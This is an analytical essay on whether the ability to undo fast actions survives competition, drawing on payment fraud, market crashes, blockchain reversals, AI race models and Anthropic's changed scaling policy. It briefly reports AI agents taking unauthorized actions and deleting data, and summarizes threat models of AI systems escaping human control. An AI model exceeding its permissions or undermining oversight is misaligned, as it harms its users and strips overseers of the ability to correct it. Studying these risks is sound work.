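By contrast, two newer bank transfer systems don't let the sender simply call a payment back. Britain's Faster Payments, launched in 2008, and Brazil's Pix, launched in 2020, move money between accounts within seconds. Both became very popular. In 2025 Tribuna de Minas reported a record of 224 million Pix payments in a single day.

Thieves also benefit from fast, final payments. In an authorized push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster deceives someone into sending a payment they could have refused to make. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). That came to £181 for every £1 million sent, or about 2p on a £100 transfer. Most customers therefore had little reason to give up instant transfers, even though a few lost their savings.

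Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. This gives banks more reason to prevent the theft, though it isn't rollback, because the thief may keep the money. Suppose a bank could stop £1 million of scam payments into its accounts by spending £300,000 on checks. Before the rule, it lost little from those scams, so the checks weren't worth buying. If it owes half the refunds, the checks could save it £500,000.

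Frontier Economics found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of this difference would probably have appeared anyway, since firms often improve after an unusually bad year. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

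Some fraud seems to have moved to payments sent abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses from these scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If fraudsters avoiding the rule caused the whole increase, the net saving would be only £34 million, less than the £44–56 million a year that the policies added to firms' other costs. That is a pessimistic assumption, and fraud might have grown without the rule. Still, the financial case is closer than it looks from the headline figure.

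Victims got more of their money back. In the rule's first 18 months, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the losses it covers, according to the PSR (2026), the regulator that wrote the rule. On Frontier Economics' broader measure, which includes many scams outside the rule, the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

Competition alone hadn't done this. Many large banks had joined a voluntary refund code, but firms outside it tended to have the highest fraud rates. From October 2023 the regulator published figures on how banks treated victims. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the poor performers lost more customers, perhaps because people don't think about refunds until they need one.

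### Chasing the money in Brazil

Brazil tries to recover the stolen money from the recipient's account. Under a return mechanism that began in November 2021, a victim disputes a Pix payment and the recipient's bank freezes whatever is left. According to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, victims can open a dispute in their bank's app without talking to anyone, and a recipient's bank can hold suspicious money for up to 72 hours.

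Brazil's mechanism for returning disputed payments recovered an average of 9.3% of the disputed value in 2025, according to the Banco Central do Brasil's *Mecanismo Especial de Devolução (MED)*. There is usually little money left to freeze because thieves quickly spread it across other accounts, and the mechanism could reach only the first account that received it. The central bank therefore extended the tracing beyond that account. Correio Braziliense (2026) reports that banks now block a suspicious account immediately and investigate afterward, and that victims can get money back within 11 days of disputing a payment.

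The Brazilian 9.3% and the British 88% measure different things, because British banks pay refunds out of their own funds even if they never find the thief.

Fraudsters can also exploit the ability to reverse a payment. In the "wrong Pix" scam that Tribuna de Minas describes, a fraudster sends someone money, says it was a mistake and asks for it back. The target sends it back as a new payment. The fraudster then disputes the original payment and may get the money back twice.

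### How people left the trading floor

People lost the ability to veto share trades within a few years. An American rule had protected exchanges where people still handled orders. It required other markets to respect those exchanges' better prices, even if a response took 10 to 20 seconds. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, limited this protection to prices that were available immediately. Exchanges responded by building electronic systems, some of which answered orders in under a millisecond.

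Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in the stocks it listed had fallen from 79.1% in 2005 to 25.1% in 2009. Trading firms were under pressure to remove even automated safeguards, because every check in a program slows it down.

This is good evidence that speed gives an exchange an operating advantage, but the slower exchange kept most of its business until the regulator stopped requiring other markets to wait for it.

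### Twenty minutes in May

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a large investor began selling about $4.1 billion worth of E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which summarizes the regulators' investigation, the investor's program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes. The same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using manual trading and more cautious programs.

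Prices collapsed, first in the futures and then in individual shares. At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in E-mini futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price stabilized and began to recover. The regulators treated this as a sign that a pause can work.

The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share that fell too fast by switching briefly from automated to manual trading. But other exchanges could keep trading the same share at lower prices. Schapiro reported disagreement about whether the slowdown drew in buyers or just sent orders elsewhere. The Chicago exchange didn't have this problem because E-minis traded nowhere else.

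After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades across the market that had been made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m. Some had gone through at a penny a share. The prospect of cancellation had made some traders less willing to buy during the crash, because they couldn't predict which trades would survive.

Suppose a share is worth $40 before the crash. A trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 and sells them at $20, for a profit of $5,000. The exchange later cancels the purchase because its price was more than 60% below $40, but lets the sale stand. The trader now owes 1,000 shares. If the price is back at $40, buying them turns the profit into a $20,000 loss. When traders can't predict which trades will be cancelled, those who would have limited the damage by buying may therefore stay away.

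The SEC and the exchanges responded with rules that covered every American market. From June 2010, a 10% price move within five minutes paused trading in a large company's shares everywhere for five minutes. In September the SEC approved, as a pilot, uniform rules on which trades the exchanges would cancel. An exchange was still extending that pilot almost nine years later (Federal Register, 2019). The exchanges later added price bands, which block trades too far from recent prices.

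### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When the market opened on August 1, 2012, a server at Knight Capital, a large American broker, kept sending orders for trades that the firm had already completed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who copied new trading software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old program on it, which the update accidentally switched on.

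In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and lost over $460 million. Staff could see a strange position building up, but nothing stopped the orders automatically when the firm passed a limit. They tried to undo the update by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old program there too.

Trade cancellation did little to help Knight. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012) reported that the exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but canceled trades in only six, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening. Schapiro refused to go beyond the rules, saying in Financial Planning's *Schapiro* that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistake. Other firms rescued the company, and its shareholders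 lost 70% of their stake.

The market let those trades stand because the people on the other side had done nothing wrong, and because a firm that could cancel any mistake would have less reason to prevent one. It canceled only the trades whose price was obviously wrong, and the firm paid for the rest.

The SEC had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders since 2011, but the rule didn't help at Knight, which had left the system that most needed a stop control without one. The SEC found Knight's controls inadequate and said that having someone double-check the installation could have prevented the disaster.

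Nasdaq wants to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays, partly to compete with digital asset platforms that never close, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026). ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that major American exchanges planned to start overnight trading on December 6, 2026.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) requires every venue open overnight to block trades outside price bands, which for most shares are 20% above and below recent prices. The exchanges chose 20% to match limits that private overnight venues already used. So at least some venues had a safeguard before this rule required it, perhaps because a wide band rarely blocks an ordinary trade.

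### Two Ethereums

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain, usually with no one in charge who can reverse an entry. In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into The DAO, an investment fund run by software. In June an attacker used a flaw to withdraw the same balance repeatedly and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

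The fund's own software prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Some wanted to return the money. Others said the whole point of a blockchain was that nobody could reverse a transaction, even a theft. On July 20, 2016, most of the network adopted new software that moved the stolen ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. The objectors kept running the old version, which became Ethereum Classic, and the attacker kept the coins on that network.

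At the end of 2025, the total value of Ethereum's currency was well over a hundred times that of Ethereum Classic's. This gap is weak evidence that users prefer a network that can reverse a theft, because Ethereum also kept the name, the foundation that supported it and most of the developers. People also join a network because others use it, so a small early lead can grow by itself.

Ethereum's later history further weakens the conclusion. In 2017 a user accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to other people, and the network didn't adopt a proposal to release it. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit, and Ethereum didn't reverse that either. Most of Ethereum's growth came while it treated transactions as final. Bitcoin, which is larger than both networks, has never reversed a theft.

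Ethereum Classic's users had rejected an agreed reversal of past transactions, but that didn't make transactions on the network final. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained control of most of the computing power that maintained it and rewrote its recent transaction history to spend the same coins twice. Such attacks are cheaper on a small network.

The Bybit theft in 2025 would also have been much harder to undo than the DAO theft in 2016. The money taken from the DAO stayed in one place, while the Bybit thieves could quickly exchange theirs, and a rollback would have canceled the transactions of many uninvolved people. Brazil's central bank had the same problem with Pix. Rollback is easiest when something holds the money in place until people notice the mistake.

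### Digital dollars that an issuer can freeze

Transfers of some of the most widely used money on blockchains can be undone. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually a dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can block an address from moving their tokens. Tether can also destroy blocked tokens and issue replacements to the victim of a theft. In August 2021, Tether froze about $33 million after a theft from Poly Network, a service for moving assets between blockchains.

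These stablecoins became the largest even though anyone who objected to freezing could use bitcoin, ether or a smaller stablecoin that nobody controls. Probably few people chose them because they could be frozen, since a well-known token is useful mainly because others accept it. But the power to freeze at least didn't stop them from growing. A 2025 US law requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens, so competition alone will no longer determine whether stablecoins in the United States can be frozen. A freeze still has to come before the thief swaps the tokens for something else, and the issuer can freeze the wrong person's tokens.

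### When an AI agent pays

AI agents can now make both reversible and final payments. Visa and Mastercard have introduced ways for agents to pay by card, with chargebacks still available. Coinbase's x402 system, released in 2025, lets a program pay in stablecoins when it requests data or a service, with no chargeback built in. Both approaches are too new to have produced fraud figures like Britain's.

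Card rules distinguish payments that the customer authorized from those they didn't. This distinction is hard to apply to AI agents, because an agent might have permission to shop and then buy the wrong thing. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, has the customer sign a digital record of what the agent may buy. That record could show whether the agent exceeded its instructions, but it wouldn't settle who pays if the instructions were vague or if a dishonest seller tricked the agent into a purchase that the instructions allowed.

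Final payments make sense for very small amounts. If an agent buys data for a cent per request and 1% of 100,000 requests are mistakes, its owner loses $10, which is probably less than one dispute would cost to handle. The danger is a program that doesn't stop, as happened at Knight. An agent stuck in a loop that makes 1,000 such requests a minute would spend $14,400 a day, but a daily cap of $50 would stop it after five minutes without anyone having to approve each payment.

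### What carries over to other AI systems

In these markets, competition hurt anyone who slowed down alone. The New York Stock Exchange lost orders to faster rivals, and its slowdown in 2010 couldn't stop trading elsewhere. Safeguards lasted better when they covered everyone using a shared system, whether a regulator imposed them or the system's operator did, as with card networks and stablecoin issuers. These safeguards interrupted trading when something looked wrong, reversed a limited set of mistakes, or made someone other than the victim cover the loss. They mostly didn't bring back human approval of each transaction.

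The actions of AI agents are harder to reverse than payments or trades. A bank can repay the victim of a theft without recovering the stolen money, but no replacement can undo a leak of medical records. Exchanges can also recognize many bad trades within seconds, because the price is far from the last one. Poor advice from an agent, or a subtle fault it introduces into software, may be less obvious, and other people may have built on its work by the time anyone notices.

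The greater difficulty is that agents have no common exchange. A pause worked in Chicago because every E-mini trade passed through one place. Firms run agents on different models, in different countries, and on their own computers. A payment network can limit what those agents spend, and a cloud provider can delay their deletions, as Railway now does, but nobody can pause everything else the agents do.

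## Will competition weed out those who keep an undo?

Several writers expect companies and states that keep people in control of AI to be slower than rivals that don't, and to lose to them, as the New York Stock Exchange did after 2005.

### Three versions of the argument

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells the argument as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies closer to full automation negotiate and deliver faster, so they win business, and they trade more and more with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that can run without people but that people depend on too much to shut down. This can happen without any company wanting it, and stopping one company would change little because another would take its place under the same pressure.

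Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection operates on AI systems because they differ from one another, some do better than others, and developers copy and adapt the ones that do well. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, by the economists Ao and Wu (2026), summarizes one step of his argument, which is that an unconstrained AI can behave responsibly when that is useful and still take profitable actions that a constrained AI has to forgo.

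*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to states and culture. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI supplies more of these, people lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. Anyone who resists the pressure to replace people eventually loses out to those who don't.

All three versions rely on an operating advantage. Critch's automated companies would win just as much business if their competitors didn't know how they worked, and nobody in these accounts has to back down because a rival has made a commitment. Hendrycks's constrained AI loses because it has fewer options, whereas in the game of chicken the driver with fewer options wins. The game theory of commitment therefore doesn't support these versions of the erosion argument. They depend on how much speed or money a firm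 gains by dropping human control, and on how much it loses from the resulting accidents.

These writers are also concerned with human involvement in general, not just the ability to undo. A company could replace its whole staff with AI, leaving no one to veto decisions or fall back on, and still keep excellent backups.

### Faster growth and a chance of ruin

Suppose 100 firms keep the ability to undo what AI does and grow 10% a year. Another 100 firms of the same size give it up and grow 12% a year, but each has a 2% chance a year of an accident that destroys the firm.

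| After ten years | With an undo | Without an undo |
|---|---|---|
| Firms left | 100 | About 82 |
| Size of each remaining firm (1 at the start) | 2.59 | 3.11 |
| Size of the whole group (100 at the start) | 259 | 254 |

Each surviving firm without an undo is about 20% larger than a firm with one, but the group as a whole is about 2% smaller. Its firms grow by 12% a year, but one in 50 is lost each year, so the group grows by an average of 9.8% a year, slightly less than the 10% for firms with an undo. The two groups would grow at the same rate if the yearly chance of ruin were about 1.8%.

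A small change in the assumptions reverses the result. If the chance of ruin were 1%, the group without an undo would end up about 8% larger. More reliable AI could therefore put firms that keep an undo at a greater competitive disadvantage, because they would give up just as much for protection they needed less often.

The two points of extra growth are also an assumption. They are plausible for a firm that drops a human veto over thousands of small actions, but much less plausible for one that drops rollback, since being able to reverse a failed change lets a firm try more things and release them sooner. If rollback adds to growth, firms that drop it grow more slowly and have more accidents, so competition favors the firms that keep it.

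Now suppose accidents are as frequent and destructive as before, but outsiders bear half the damage. These outsiders might be customers whose data leaked, lenders who aren't repaid, or people who never dealt with the firm. A firm that has an accident loses half its size and carries on. The group without an undo then grows 10.9% a year and ends up about 8% larger than the group with one, just as if the AI had become twice as safe. In this example, the group without an undo grows faster on average once outsiders bear more than about 11% of each loss.

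### Copying the survivors

A manager deciding whether to keep an undo will probably look at firms that still exist. After ten years, all 82 surviving firms without an undo are larger than every firm with one. But this comparison leaves out the 18 that failed, so survivorship bias makes dropping the undo look better than it was.

Imitation can therefore spread a practice that growth alone would not. Suppose a newcomer replaces each failed firm and copies the largest companies it can see, and each year 5% of the firms that still have an undo drop it to copy those companies too. After ten years, only about 60 of the original 100 still have one, even though dropping it makes firms slightly worse off on average.

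In an industry with few firms, there may be no failures to learn from. If only five firms had dropped the undo, there would be a 36% chance that all five survived ten years. Firms that rely on the same AI model could also fail together. If one flaw would ruin all of them in the same year, there is an 82% chance that none fails in ten years, and any firm that kept an undo would look wasteful during that time.

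Smaller accidents can correct this impression. PocketOS and Replit's customer both got their data back, and other companies could learn from what happened to them without waiting for one to go bankrupt. But managers can learn this way only if companies admit to their small accidents and those accidents have the same causes as the ruinous ones.

### An AI that can only cooperate

In his argument, Hendrycks treats a constraint on an AI purely as a handicap. Ao and Wu ask what happens if other people can see the constraint and respond to it. In their model, people meet strangers at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Their example uses the payoffs given earlier: each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

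Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. Others are *conditional cooperators*, who enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to cheating, but cooperate only if they think the stranger is at least 50% likely to do the same. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is, so if conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, they don't trust strangers enough to cooperate. Everyone then defects and gets 1.

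Each person now chooses an AI agent to act for them. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Both players see which kind the other has chosen before they act. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it will cooperate, so they cooperate too. Someone who chooses a moral AI can therefore secure cooperation that a promise could not. This advantage is strategic because it depends on the other player seeing the constraint.

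Selfish people can see it too. They choose the unconstrained AI, defect against every moral AI they meet, and get a payoff of 5. The table shows what Ao and Wu's formulas give when conditional cooperators make up less than half the population. The payoffs leave out the pleasure conditional cooperators take in cooperating.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them who use moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
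|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 60% | 1.16 | 1.80 |
| 1 in 4 | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 1 in 6 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When one person in three is a conditional cooperator, both conditional cooperators and selfish people earn more with moral AI than the payoff of 1 they would get without it. But selfish people gain more, and under the model's assumptions, the type that earns more gradually becomes more common. As conditional cooperators become rarer, a moral AI meets fewer people who will return its cooperation, so fewer people want one. When conditional cooperators fall to one in six, demand reaches zero and the technology disappears, leaving the population with fewer cooperative people than before.

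The outcome resembles Hendrycks's prediction, but Ao and Wu stress that the reason is almost the opposite. People wanted the constraint because it worked, and its success rewarded those who took advantage of it.

Ao and Wu then change the assumptions. If people see a stranger's choice of AI only 80% of the time, the constraint earns less trust and demand for it ends sooner, which leaves conditional cooperators at 21% of the population instead of 17%. If the constraint fails 10% of the time and gives the user a free choice, users keep the trust that the constraint earns and occasionally get to cheat. Demand and selection against cooperative people then last a little longer, until the share of conditional cooperators falls to 15.5%. Demand still reaches zero in both cases.

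The last change, which has a much larger effect, lets people refuse to deal with a stranger after seeing the stranger's AI, in which case both get 0.5. Everyone can now choose moral AI and refuse anyone who hasn't. Even selfish people do this, because switching to an unconstrained AI would reduce their payoff from 3 to 0.5. Both types of people then earn the same, so selection favors neither and moral AI survives.

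Refusal makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the model has other equilibria in which selfish people still earn more. With a payoff of 0.5 for refusing, some of these exist even when conditional cooperators are only about 8% of the population. In the original version, selection would already have stopped at that level. The equilibrium a population reaches depends on what people expect of one another.

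The decline in demand may be too slow to matter much, because it depends on human preferences changing. That could take a generation, while a company can replace its AI supplier in a week. Real businesses also deal with the same partners repeatedly and can remember who cheated. And a moral AI is not the same as an undo, since it takes an option away from its user instead of giving one to the people in charge.

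The right to refuse applies most directly to an undo. If enough customers and suppliers refused to deal with agents whose actions nobody could reverse, a firm would need an undo to do business. Card networks already do something like this by requiring every shop that takes their cards to accept chargebacks.

### Racing at an expected loss

In the growth example, firms that keep an undo can fade away without anyone foreseeing it. Firms may also give up safety knowingly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of a catastrophe ("doom" in the paper) but delays the company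 in reaching AGI.

In the model, when more companies share a fixed total of resources, they put a larger fraction of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. The companies race even when there are more of them than a critical number, above which they expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI.

An example with invented numbers shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. The winner gains 100, and if there is a catastrophe, every company loses 50, including any that stayed out. Four companies are already racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. If a fifth joins, the chance rises to 42%. The fifth company expects to lose 20 if it stays out. If it joins, it has a one in five chance of winning provided there is no catastrophe, which is worth 11.6, and it expects to lose 21 from a catastrophe, so its overall expected loss is 9.4. It therefore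 joins, although all five companies would be better off if nobody raced.

In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger depends on how many companies there are. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can let companies spend more on both safety and speed when there are few of them.

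The school also reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This reverses the usual argument about commitment. It resembles the price contest, where a firm gained by binding itself to a higher price because its rival then raised its price too. A company that could prove it would stop might therefore have a strategic advantage over one that kept its options open. The model assumes that companies fear a shared catastrophe, so its prediction doesn't apply to a rival that thinks the danger is negligible.

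Companies might also slow down without binding themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose products become dangerous when they get too far ahead of safety research, which advances steadily. The leading firm may follow a pattern the paper calls pacing, in which it advances a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Pacing is easier to sustain if firms bear more of the harm they do to society. But under one standard assumption about how the danger grows, the firms may still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as they can.

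Removing competition would not remove all of the pressure to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides that pressure into three parts: firms care less about the distant future, some of the danger falls on others, and firms want to beat their rivals to a prize. A monopolist would still have the first two reasons.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. If companies behave the same way, those that are losing may be the first to give up the ability to undo what their AI does. However, the experiment was a simplified game, and participants did not have a real company at stake.

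### Making the firm pay

Courts can make a firm pay for the damage it does to others. In the growth example, full liability would restore the original result, in which the group that kept an undo came out slightly ahead. But a firm can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 billion does $10 billion of damage, its owners lose at most a tenth of that amount, so even perfect courts would leave them with too little reason to prevent it.

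Someone also has to prove who caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace. A deleted database is easier to trace to an agent than a million slightly worse loan decisions.

Two cases in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) show the strength and limits of liability. Under pressure from imported cars in the 1960s, Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. After fatal fires, it recalled 1.5 million vehicles in 1978. Boeing hurried to update the 737 to compete with Airbus. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators grounded the 737 MAX for well over a year, and Boeing lost many billions of dollars. Rushing was expensive for both companies, but they paid only after people had died, and both stayed in business.

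Insurance could make the danger visible earlier. Suppose an insurer covers the ruinous accidents in the growth example and charges each firm its expected loss. Firms without an undo would pay 2% of their value each year and grow by 9.8%, while firms with one would pay nothing and grow by 10%. Managers would see the price of dropping the undo in their premiums, so they wouldn't have to learn it from failures they can't see.

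The insurer has to know which firms have a working undo, though. If it can't tell and charges everyone 1%, firms with an undo grow by 8.9% and firms without one by 10.9%. Firms that keep an undo would then be subsidizing the others, and insurance would make firms drop their undo faster. An insurer would also struggle to price an accident that has never happened, or one that could hit all its customers at once.

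### Customers who leave

Customers could punish a careless firm without help from courts or insurers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this possibility with two teams that share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips safety precautions moves faster, but customers may find out and refuse to use its product, in which case it earns nothing.

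Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, so that against one careful rival it gets 60% of the market instead of half. If slowness were the only drawback of precautions, skipping them would raise the team's expected share only if the chance of being found out was below one in six. Customers therefore don't need to catch every offender, provided they leave the ones they catch.

Customers may not leave a company because it lacks an undo. The British banks that treated fraud victims worst didn't clearly lose customers after figures on this were published. Customers who buy an undo directly are more likely to notice if it's missing, as when a business paying for a hosting service asks about backups. They are less likely to notice if a supplier's staff can no longer do the work without AI.

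### How slowly selection can work

Competition also drives out firms with a small disadvantage more slowly than the erosion argument suggests. Suppose the growth example had no chance of ruin, so that firms without an undo grew 12% a year and firms with one grew 10%. If each group started with half the market, the faster group would need about 122 years to reach 90%. AI and the law could both change greatly in that time.

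Inefficient firms can survive for a long time. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Differences that large could not persist if markets quickly eliminated somewhat less productive firms. Local customers, patents, established brands and the trouble of switching suppliers give firms some slack, which they could use to keep an undo.

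The strongest reply is that AI could create differences in growth much larger than two percentage points. If firms without an undo grew 40% a year and the others still grew 10%, the faster group would go from half the market to 90% in about nine years. The New York Stock Exchange lost most of its share of trading even faster, because traders could send their orders elsewhere instantly. Competition will probably weed out firms with an undo fastest where customers can switch as easily as those traders and where a human check adds a noticeable delay.

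The ability to undo what AI does can also disappear without competitive selection. Users of coding agents stopped approving each action because the requests were tedious, and doctors who used AI seem to have lost some skill within months. Weak competition doesn't prevent these losses, and it may even make them easier for managers to overlook.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a conditional promise to pause AI development and deployment from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and cited its competitors as a reason. It had first published the policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pausing if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before it had the required protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling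 Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment."

The old promise was a weak commitment. Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it chose, so going back on the promise would mainly damage its reputation. According to Williams and Freund, the first version also let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to actually pause, though they acknowledge that many people thought the promise was binding.

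Anthropic's main explanation is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added when it published this reasoning in February that the situation had not yet arisen, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes that statement. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

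The company's announcement, Anthropic (2026), gives further reasons. The company had expected the capability thresholds to provide clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it also lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest protections were more than any single company could achieve alone. The announcement cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible."

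Williams and Freund also mention that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could force the company into a very expensive upgrade or a pause. A promise to stop when the evidence of danger is strong enough can thus distort the evidence. This would be less of a problem if outsiders could check whether the promise had been triggered.

Anthropic gave up a promise to interrupt development, but it kept its existing protections and its ability to interrupt, which is one part of its capacity to undo. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. It did pause some training in 2026 after Claude took unauthorized actions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi worries that dropping the promise may lead the company to lose the ability too,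 because nothing now makes it stay practically able to pause.

In the new policy, Anthropic also promises to follow some of its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. This promise resembles the programs that cooperate only with programs like themselves, and it has the same weakness, because each company must be able to check what the others are doing.

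The case fits part of the erosion argument. Competition weakened a safeguard before the company had lost anything by keeping it. But this happened because Anthropic expected to fall behind if it ever had to pause, and changed its policy. Selection had not eliminated a more careful firm. A company competing for customers and investors has an obvious financial interest in reaching Anthropic's conclusion, even if the reasoning is sincere.

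The case is harder to interpret as evidence about commitment. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that rivals will slow down if a company credibly binds itself to caution. Anthropic had hoped for a similar effect, which it called a "race to the top," and it got part of it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Imitation can therefore spread safeguards as well as erode them. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, and Anthropic never had to pause under its old promise, so nobody knows whether rivals would have stopped too. The promise's exceptions also made it too easy to reverse to be a good test of the model.

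Williams and Freund now fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Many people in the industry seem to agree that one company can't solve the problem alone. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

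## What can keep those who preserve an undo from losing?

A firm that keeps a human check on its AI can lose because the check makes it slower and more expensive to run than its rivals. It can also lose when a rival visibly commits to a course it can't reverse, which forces the firm to give way. A law that makes every competitor keep the same check removes the speed and cost advantage of dropping it.

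Such a law can reduce the strategic advantage too. If both drivers in a game of chicken must keep their steering wheels, neither can win by throwing one out. A firm that illegally drops the check to intimidate a rival has to let the rival know, and the rival can report it. Cheating to save money will be harder to catch, because the firm gains even if nobody finds out.

### A stop button for high-risk systems

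The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can notice malfunctions, "disregard, override or reverse" the output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Suppliers have to provide these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate."

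The article clearly requires one of the four parts of undo capacity, interruption. It requires a veto only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. Reversing an output is less than rollback. A bank employee can overturn an AI's refusal of a mortgage, but by then someone else may have bought the house. The article doesn't require firms to keep staff who could do the work without the AI.

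The high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and border control, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS would usually fall outside it, and the Act excludes military systems altogether.

Even where the article applies, it evens out competitors' costs of building a stop button more than their costs of using one. Suppose two lenders buy the same software, each refuses 1,000 loans a day, and both pay reviewers €200 a day. The first employs 20 reviewers. The second employs one, who can overturn any refusal but has time to read only a few. The first lender still spends €3,800 a day more. A regulator could object that one reviewer isn't enough, but the second lender can dispute what is proportionate. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also reports a warning that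 people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't see how the system reached them.

The duty was supposed to apply from August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed it to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay the law's most consequential change. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected.

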